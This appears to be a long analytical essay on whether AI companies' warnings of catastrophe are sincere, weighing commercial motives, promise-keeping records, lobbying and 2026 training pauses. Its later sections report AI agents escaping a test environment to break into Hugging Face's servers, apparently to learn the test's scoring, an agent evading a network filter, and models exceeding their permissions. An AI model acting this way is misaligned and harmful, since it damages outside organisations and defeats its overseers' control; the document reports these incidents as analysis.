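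An Anthropic spokesperson answered the charge by pointing out that the company has called for regulation for several years, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). This reply has some force, because Anthropic was much smaller when it began doing so and might have struggled to comply with the rules it was requesting, though it could have expected to grow.

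Sacks objects that a laboratory that wants to slow down can do so without anyone's permission. Amodei replies that a joint slowdown between rivals would need a waiver from competition law, since regulators might treat it as collusion. His reply doesn't explain why a worried company could not slow down alone.

Anthropic's accusers have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, Gomez runs a competitor of Anthropic, and LeCun worked for another. Their accusations also need independent evidence, by the standard they apply to Anthropic.

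### Attention drawn from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger lies in today's job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. She thinks the companies are more comfortable talking about catastrophe because it is less divisive than data centres, surveillance or war.

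*Nature* made the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 editorial. According to a passage reproduced on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating technology firms. The editorial also objected to who does the talking, quoting Amba Kak, who leads AI Now, as saying that industry leaders' open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

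The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. His question shows that the two concerns are compatible in principle, but not whether one crowds out the other in practice, which researchers can measure.

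*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's current harms. Seeing accounts of AI as an existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, one of which is that talk of extinction leads politicians to focus their bills on future systems, and finds them largely unsupported. Attention to immediate problems had not fallen, and in some cases it had grown alongside the talk of extinction.

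Neither result settles the matter for institutions. Parliamentary committees have a fixed number of hearings and research funders have fixed budgets, so one risk could displace another on their agendas even though a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves that possibility open and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiment doesn't refute Kak's complaint either, since executives could dominate the discussion even if the public worried about everything equally.

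By autumn 2026 the two subjects partly overlapped, because the Hugging Face attack had harmed a company and added to Amodei's fear of a larger disaster.

### A defence prepared in advance

The Hindustan Times columnist concludes that the companies give warnings to avoid blame. If an AI system attacks the internet or a government's computers, the companies will face lawsuits and public anger, and warning now protects them from both. An executive who asked for regulation and was refused can later blame the government.

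The legal half of this theory is weak. To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a published warning helps to show that. A claimant's lawyer could quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, so it evidently doesn't expect its warnings to remove the liability. Warnings protect the company better against its own shareholders, who can't easily complain about a risk they read about before they bought shares. That explains the warnings in the prospectus, which had to disclose risks by law, but does little to explain the essays that Amodei wrote voluntarily.

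The claim that companies benefit politically from their warnings is harder to dismiss. A company can easily build a record of concern, which might help it after a disaster. But a company that was sincerely afraid would leave the same record, so outsiders have little evidence of its motive until a disaster happens and the company uses its warnings as an excuse.

### Where the explanations conflict

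| What the company gains from warning | What has to happen | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Money from investors and customers | They are impressed, and the company stays free to sell | Strict rules, or frightened customers |
| Protection from smaller rivals | Legislators act, and the rules fall mainly on others | A hostile government, or limits on the most capable models |
| Less scrutiny of present harms | Institutions spend their time on future dangers instead | Institutions that deal with both |
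| A defence against blame | People accept that the company spoke up and others failed to act | A court that treats the warning as proof of knowledge |

Sacks thinks that warnings lead to regulation, while *Nature* argued that they weaken the case for it. Both can be right only if warnings lead to rules about future models while holding off rules about current products. A company that attracts investors by persuading them its product is dangerous may also persuade legislators, and a law that delays its next model lowers the value of its shares.

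A company could have several motives, and motives could differ between companies. But a critic who switches freely between the four explanations can account for any outcome, so used this way, they give no reason to expect one outcome over another. The critic can say the warning was advertising if shares rise, a bid for regulation if they fall, and an attempt to build a defence if the government refuses to act.

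The reaction in Washington counts against the capture theory. In September 2026 President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" that helps China and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a trojan horse". If Amodei and Altman wanted favourable rules from this administration, their warnings were a poor way to get them. They may have been looking beyond this administration, since large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections have made regulation more likely.

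Some of Anthropic's troubles with the government arose from its conditions of sale rather than its warnings. In February 2026 Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It is just as hard to isolate how much the warnings have hurt public opinion of the companies, because people also object to data centres near their homes and to the threat to their jobs.

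### What investors and the public did

AI stocks fell after Amodei's September essay (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*), and chip stocks lost 5.9% in a single session (Scott, 2026, *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*). This is weak evidence that warning of catastrophe loses a company money, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares and the losses fell on other companies. A chipmaker also sells less if its customers slow down, whether or not AI is dangerous, so the fall may reflect the proposed slowdown more than the danger.

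Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay and announced that the company would delay training its next model. The Nasdaq Composite rose only 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). A cynic could take this as proof that companies profit from showing restraint.

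Several other things could have caused the rise. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) notes that the shares had fallen 26.5% in the four days after the listing and were already recovering. They had gained about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated summary, lists an analyst's higher revenue estimate and the stock's addition to MSCI's share indexes, which obliges some funds to buy it. It classes the training delay as bad news for the shares. With so many influences on one day, the rise can't show what investors thought of the warning.

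No published study appears to have measured how an AI company's own warnings affect its share price, fundraising or sales. The closest is *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of harm, then tests whether shares more exposed to each type of news earn different returns. The results vary by type, and shares more exposed to news about misinformation earned higher average returns. Because the study covers the stock market's response to news from all sources, it can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI gained from issuing warnings.

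There is slightly more evidence about the public. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment shows that stories about extinction can raise concern about catastrophe, as the capture theory requires. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 14,239 survey observations, finds that people's preferences about AI regulation vary with how risky they think AI is, even after allowing for their ideology and their trust in technology firms. Neither study tests the question most relevant to these theories, which is whether a warning is more or less persuasive when it comes from a company that sells AI.

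### Altman's changes of tone

If warnings follow incentives, they should change when the incentives do. Altman is the best test case because his tone has varied so much. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has collected many of his statements up to November 2025.

In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". That year he also urged the Senate to require federal licences and outside audits. He was already choosing his words to suit his audience, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He did not mention extinction to Congress, but listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity.

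By 2025 Sam Altman was much calmer. He told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". In September 2026 he said that OpenAI would "melt" all its chips if necessary to keep humanity alive.

The calmer tone of 2025 fits an incentive to please a new administration that disliked regulation, but it fits poorly with the theory that companies warn of catastrophe to advertise themselves. If alarm reliably raised money, Altman had good reason to use it that year, when OpenAI needed a lot of capital. He didn't, and investors still valued the company at $500 billion in October.

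Altman's return to alarm in 2026 has too many possible causes for us to infer his motive. OpenAI was preparing to list, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees across the industry were demanding a slowdown, and his main rival had just published an essay. He would have had reason to speak up that September whether he had learned something frightening or just wanted to share the credit for caution. However, OpenAI had already called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025 and suggested that the whole field might need to slow down. This was eight months before the attack and seven before the company announced its first step towards a listing, so neither event can explain the whole change. Altman also sharpened his tone while the president was mocking the subject, so he was probably not trying to please the White House.

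Amodei's warnings have changed less. He warned Congress about AI-enabled biological weapons in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's leaders as raising extreme risks regularly and without prompting. He may be consistent because he believes what he says, or because a reputation for candour has always suited Anthropic. Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does think he holds back. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by thezvi, complains that he asks readers to take extinction seriously but not to speak of it too plainly or demand anything too burdensome. If that is right, his incentives have made his warnings milder than his beliefs.

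### The companies that play the danger down

AI companies can issue warnings at little expense, so if warnings were profitable for every company, all of them would issue them, but many don't. In the Future of Life Institute's record to November 2025, Meta and its leaders rarely addressed extreme risks, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." Alibaba's leaders hardly mentioned the subject. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out.

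This rules out the idea that talk of extinction is good business for anyone selling AI, but the same warning could still help a young company and harm an old one. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can pay for AI out of their profits, so they have less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to excite investors about a distant future. They also have large existing businesses that new regulation might disturb.

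Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, regularly discusses extreme risks in interviews, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its other leaders do not. They answer to the same shareholders, so the company's financial interest can't fully explain the difference. It may be due to Hassabis's convictions, or to their audiences, since he speaks mainly to scientists and Pichai mainly to investors.

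Silence from the other companies is poor evidence that AI is safe, because they have their own reasons to keep quiet. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is an extreme case, since Beijing told it not to speak to the media without approval. Amodei's explanation is less flattering to his rivals, though also convenient for him. He wrote in January that "the least responsible players" argue hardest against regulation, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. By September 2026 the silence was less complete, as both Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly supported Amodei's call.

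### A self-serving warning can be true

This evidence bears on whether the speakers mean what they say, but not on whether they are right. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from talk of burglary, but one would check police records, not the firm's accounts, to learn how common burglary is. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about AI on their website. Even if executives exploit the danger to promote their products, we can't learn from that how a machine smarter than people would behave.

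The website's advice to ignore the executives and study the arguments is sound for anyone able to follow it. Most legislators and voters can't judge the technical case and must rely on testimony, so a witness's motives matter to them. But a warning that a company would have given whether or not the danger was real is no evidence either way, so it gives them no reason to conclude that the danger was invented.

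Some warnings have come from people with less to gain from them. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, before OpenAI existed, though he has since founded an AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they and other researchers were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before any of these companies began, and that they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish. Like Altman's 2015 blog post, those warnings came before there was a product to promote. In 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15%. She had no financial interest in AI companies, but she is a lawyer and could have absorbed the idea from the companies she regulated, so her estimate may not be independent of their warnings.

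Events are better evidence than opinions of either kind. A September analysis in the Hindustan Times argues that the warnings have grown louder because the risk has grown, and points out that AI systems from several laboratories have attacked outside organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to sell, accidentally launched such an attack while testing a model. These incidents do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they happened regardless of what Amodei and Altman hoped to gain by talking about them.

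## How the companies' earlier promises have fared

Since 2023, AI companies have made promises about computing power, security, testing and regulation. Outsiders can check some of these against what the companies did.

### When a good record is evidence

A kept promise is stronger evidence that a company is reliable when keeping it means giving up revenue. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be reliable, keeping its word unless something unforeseen prevents it, or opportunistic, keeping its word only when that suits it. A report on what a new model can do is also good advertising, so perhaps 95% of reliable companies and 90% of opportunistic ones would keep a promise to publish one. Seeing a company keep five such promises raises the chance that it is reliable from 50% to only about 57%. If keeping a promise means giving up revenue, perhaps 90% of reliable companies would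 keep it but only 30% of opportunistic ones, so seeing a company keep just one raises the chance from 50% to 75%.

This assumes that the listener can see what the company did. If outsiders discover only one breach in ten, 99% of reliable companies and 93% of opportunistic ones will have no known breach of the costly promise. A clean record would then raise the chance that a company is reliable only from 50% to about 52%.

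Reputation also gives a company a reason to keep its promises only if the company expects its reputation to matter in the future. Suppose public trust is worth 1 unit a year to a company, and the company values a benefit one year away at 0.9 of its full worth, two years away at 0.81, and so on. If the trust lasts indefinitely, it is worth 9 units in total, so the company would keep a promise even if it could gain 5 by breaking it. If the company expects the race for powerful AI to end in two years and trust to be worthless afterwards, the trust is worth only 1.71, and the company would break the promise. Companies that sincerely expect AI to transform the world soon may therefore have less reason than ordinary firms to protect their reputations.

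### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which AI companies need for both research and products and are always short of. The pledge therefore looked like a large sacrifice, and some observers immediately gave OpenAI credit for it. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary, called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

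Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that its computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. They also said that executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

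Kahn's sources were anonymous, and the recent closure of their project may have biased their accounts of its budget. They also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. But they agreed on the shortfall, Leike complained on the record, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

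It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined how to measure the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth. If it meant 5% a year, OpenAI would have had to provide only about 4% by the time the team closed, so a figure well below 20% would not prove a breach. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have provided 1% a year for three years and kept its promise with 17% in the year to July 2027. The refused requests and the team's closure are stronger evidence against OpenAI than its failure to provide 20%, since a company that planned to catch up later would have had little reason to disband the team that was to use the computing power.

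The announcement also didn't specify who would get the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expected many teams to contribute. In July 2024, a *Letter to OpenAI* from the office of Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the company would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power was going to safety research. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, which he said covered safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote the next day that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. OpenAI had broadened the pledge from solving one research problem to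 spending on safety in general, which could include work it needed to do anyway to sell its products.

Employees were in the best position to notice a breach, but they had reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later promised not to enforce most of these agreements and said it had changed its documents.

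### Scores against the White House commitments

In the same month that OpenAI announced Superalignment, it and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated content.

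In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text. Two of them independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

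| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average was 53%. xAI doesn't appear because it never signed. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices. Joining may have helped them keep their promises, or the companies that joined may already have been doing the work.

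Companies did best on the promises that required the least sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored any points for sharing non-public information with the government, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because the five companies that scored above zero got at most 66.7% each, so the average across all 16 could not exceed 20.8%.

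The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing where images and audio came from. Many companies got full marks because they made no image or audio models. The eight that did make them still largely kept the promise, averaging 84%, mostly because they had adopted a common industry standard.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. It might guard its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. A company could also earn a point without doing what people hoped for, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that had the opposite effect. Meta scored for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual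 exploitation. OpenAI scored for advancing AI safety research in the period when it closed the Superalignment team. The scoring also can't separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway.

Altman's post about the 20% made a second promise, which went better. He wrote that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Early testing could have delayed a release or revealed embarrassing problems, so signing the agreements is better evidence of the companies' reliability than publishing another report on capabilities.

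### Seoul and the safety index

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Several large developers published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese company then called Zhipu, had also signed. Well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai still had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had not made the Seoul promise.

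The index, published in July 2026, is the latest edition of a twice-yearly report card. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
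| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

Publishing a framework fulfils only the easier part of the Seoul promise. The reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group.

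They also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. The same four had once banned military uses of their technology but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Openly changing a policy isn't lying, but these reversals show that such policies may not last.

These grades cover safety practices in general, so a company can score badly without having broken a promise. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's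 survey, so the reviewers had less evidence of anything those companies did well. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

A panel inclined to worry would probably give every company lower grades, so the companies' ranking is more reliable than their grades. The White House study used a different method and evidence from 18 months earlier, and it also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, above Meta.

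### Calls for regulation and lobbying on bills

A company that asks for regulation implies that it would support a reasonable bill, though it hasn't promised to. Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing of AI in May 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue over severe harm. Kwon argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also objected to the bill. Musk, who owns xAI, said that California should probably pass it, although xAI later received an F in the safety index.

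Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic gave more support than the other large developers, but it did so late and only for a weaker bill, which Newsom vetoed.

The next year California passed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had joined certain federal or European schemes as already complying with state rules. Meta set up a political fund in California to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI.

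The companies also split over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each urged the White House to override state rules on AI. That June, Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state-by-state regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Brockman later co-signed the November 2026 memo in which OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence.

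A company can want regulation and still oppose a bad bill, and 50 different state laws would be a burden. But overriding state laws without a strong federal law to replace them would leave the companies with fewer rules than before. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation. It told Google DeepMind and OpenAI to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

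*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that such rules should be federal, so it can't make the same objection to these bills. If it supports only a version that overrides state laws, that will suggest it cares more about preemption than about federal oversight.

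### Promises too vague to break

Some promises can't be tested because no conduct would count as breaking them. Suppose a company drafts the promise "In 2027 we will use at least 20% of our computing power for research on controlling AI, and an outside auditor will publish the figure," and its lawyers change it to "Over the coming years we intend to dedicate significant resources to safety, as needed." Both versions sound responsible, but the second drops the date, the minimum and the audit that would let outsiders check whether the company had kept its promise.

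| First draft | Final version | What the company may now do |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | Over the coming years | Spend nothing in any particular year |
| We will | We intend to | Change its mind |
| At least 20% of our computing power | Significant resources | Spend any amount it calls significant |
| Research on controlling AI | Safety | Count spam filters and customer support |
| An auditor will publish the figure | Nothing | Keep the figure secret |
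| No exceptions | As needed | Decide that there is no need |

The last change alone would make it impossible to judge a company's reliability by whether it keeps the promise. Only the company decides what spending is needed, so it can spend nothing and say that nothing was needed. A reliable company and an opportunistic one would therefore both be certain to keep the promise.

Some of the companies' real promises are almost too vague to break. One of the White House commitments reads "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and goes on to list equally broad aims such as advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own minimum standard for each aim, and they question whether such high-level commitments mean anything. In a 2026 essay about the speed of AI progress, OpenAI promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".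 The essay says the situation calls for extreme caution, which may well be sincere. But the promise doesn't specify a level of danger at which OpenAI would stop, so the company could keep building larger models indefinitely without breaking it.

Companies can have honest reasons for wording commitments loosely. Nobody in 2023 knew which safety research would matter by 2026, and a company tied to a poorly chosen number might waste money meeting it. But vague wording also hurts a company that follows through, because it can't prove that it kept its word. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show completion, which still leaves the company free to choose its methods. Even when a commitment includes a number, as OpenAI's 20% pledge did, people can still argue about whether the company kept it unless it also sets a schedule and defines which work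 counts.

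## What pauses, withheld models and resignations show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models, interrupted training and postponed launches, citing safety, while some of their employees resigned or took their fears to reporters. These acts are better evidence of sincerity than words only if an insincere company or employee would have been unwilling to make the same sacrifice. That depends on how much work stopped, what the company or employee gave up, and whether the act had some other benefit, such as protecting secrets or avoiding lawsuits.

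### The model that Anthropic kept from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Mythos could find software flaws that the best human experts would struggle to find and, unlike earlier models, write the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

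Such decisions are rare. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes Mythos as the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 whose developer delayed its general release for fear of disrupting society. OpenAI had worried that GPT-2 would make misinformation much easier to produce, a fear that proved exaggerated. Amodei says that Anthropic also held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, to avoid starting an arms race. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* recounts his view that Anthropic probably lost the lead among consumers as a result. Nobody can check that, because it depends on how many people would have bought Claude if Anthropic had released it then.

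Amodei said in October that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February and opened one to the public in June, a wait of four months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). He also claimed that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news articles, takes this quote from Reuters. But the four months include testing that any new model needs. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched Mythos on the day of the April announcement, withholding it delayed public access by nine weeks, until the company released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone on 9 June.

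Anthropic kept some of the revenue during those weeks. It priced the preview at $125 per million output tokens (the words and word pieces a model writes), about three times what the most expensive public models cost in November, according to figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It also donated $100 million in access credits. A high price can mean a model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power would want to limit the number of customers anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was preparing to restrict a similar model to a small set of companies, so Anthropic risked losing fewer customers to it than if OpenAI had sold to anyone.

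Anthropic also gained from the restriction. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* points out that the restriction made the company look responsible and slowed copying by rivals, and warns that the large firms with access could use safety as an excuse to shut out smaller ones. A model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for its developer. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* accepts Anthropic's account of the danger because the partners included the world's biggest technology and security firms, and a bluff would have quickly backfired. This is a good reason to believe Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed, but it doesn't show why Anthropic held the model back.

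Some restrictions that year came from the government. In June Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 because of a directive from the US Commerce Department, and the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Complying with the government does not show what a company believes, so these episodes are not evidence for or against its sincerity.

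### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

Most of the later pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to an insider cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the incident began a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about building larger models safely. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

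In August OpenAI began pausing the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) that prepares its models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained the next month in *Path to Astra*. It also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which had shown potentially critical hacking abilities. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

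In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India reported a more recent trigger, an agent that got around a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the length of the pause depended on its own judgment.

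News came on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that it had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. By 25 November, less than two months later, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Parekh's price comparison.

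OpenAI also said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff that the listing might not come until 2027, so the company was giving up less than it might seem.

| What OpenAI did | Likely cost | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training for two weeks in August | A short delay to later models | It needed to learn how its agents had escaped |
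| Paused training again in September | Unclear, as the company set no end date | Agents that probe government websites create legal trouble |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to two months' sales of a better model | Customers could sue over an agent that exceeds its permissions |
| Put off its listing | Small, as long as private investors supply money | Its growth was slowing and AI shares were falling |

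These measures may have made OpenAI's models safer, but they are weak evidence that the company fears a catastrophe. A company that thought talk of extinction was nonsense would also stop its agents from breaking into other firms, because the victims could sue and customers might leave. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of the four, since OpenAI withheld a nearly finished product, but the company also had a commercial reason to do so, because a product that ignores its permissions is hard to sell.

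Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Fortune, 2026). A company that decides case by case can pause only when it has little to lose, so its pauses may make it look more willing to make sacrifices than it is.

### Anthropic's pauses and its November measures

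Anthropic's response to the summer's incidents changed within weeks. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Just over two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, stopped developing new product features, and set security criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. The two statements may not conflict, since the pause covered only the riskier kinds of training.

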